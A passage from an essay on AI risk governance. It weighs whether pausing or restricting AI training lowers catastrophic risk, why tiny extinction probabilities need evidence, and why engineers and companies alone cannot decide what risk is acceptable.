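The two sides therefore have to agree on whether a pause would reduce the risk, but not on whether that risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. A pause might give researchers time to find better ways to control AI, or it might let a less careful developer catch up, which could raise the risk. The calculation is also easy to abuse. Someone could use it to justify stopping almost any technology by describing a way it might end the world and assigning that story a chance of one in 10,000. A number that small needs some evidence, such as experiments or a detailed account of how the catastrophe would happen.

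Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow's advice not to build certain systems too pessimistic, since simpler and looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. But they agree that engineers can't decide how much risk is acceptable. Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" because they also involve morality and politics. Engineers can estimate how a delay or an approval step would affect the operations agent, but those estimates can't settle whether eight billion people should accept a disputed chance of extinction in return for faster medical research. The companies that would profit from the research should not answer that question alone.

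The dispute matters less where AI is easy to do without. People who disagree completely about superhuman AI can still agree to keep today's AI away from nuclear launch decisions, because officers already do that job. The choice is harder for training more capable models, because both the harm it might cause and the loss from forgoing it are uncertain. The best argument for restricting training is that governments can lift a restriction later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Authorities gradually relaxed the rules on gene splicing, for example, as they gained experience. If one country restricts AI alone, however, a rival may gain a lead that is harder to undo than the restriction, so the argument is much stronger when the main competitors share the restriction.
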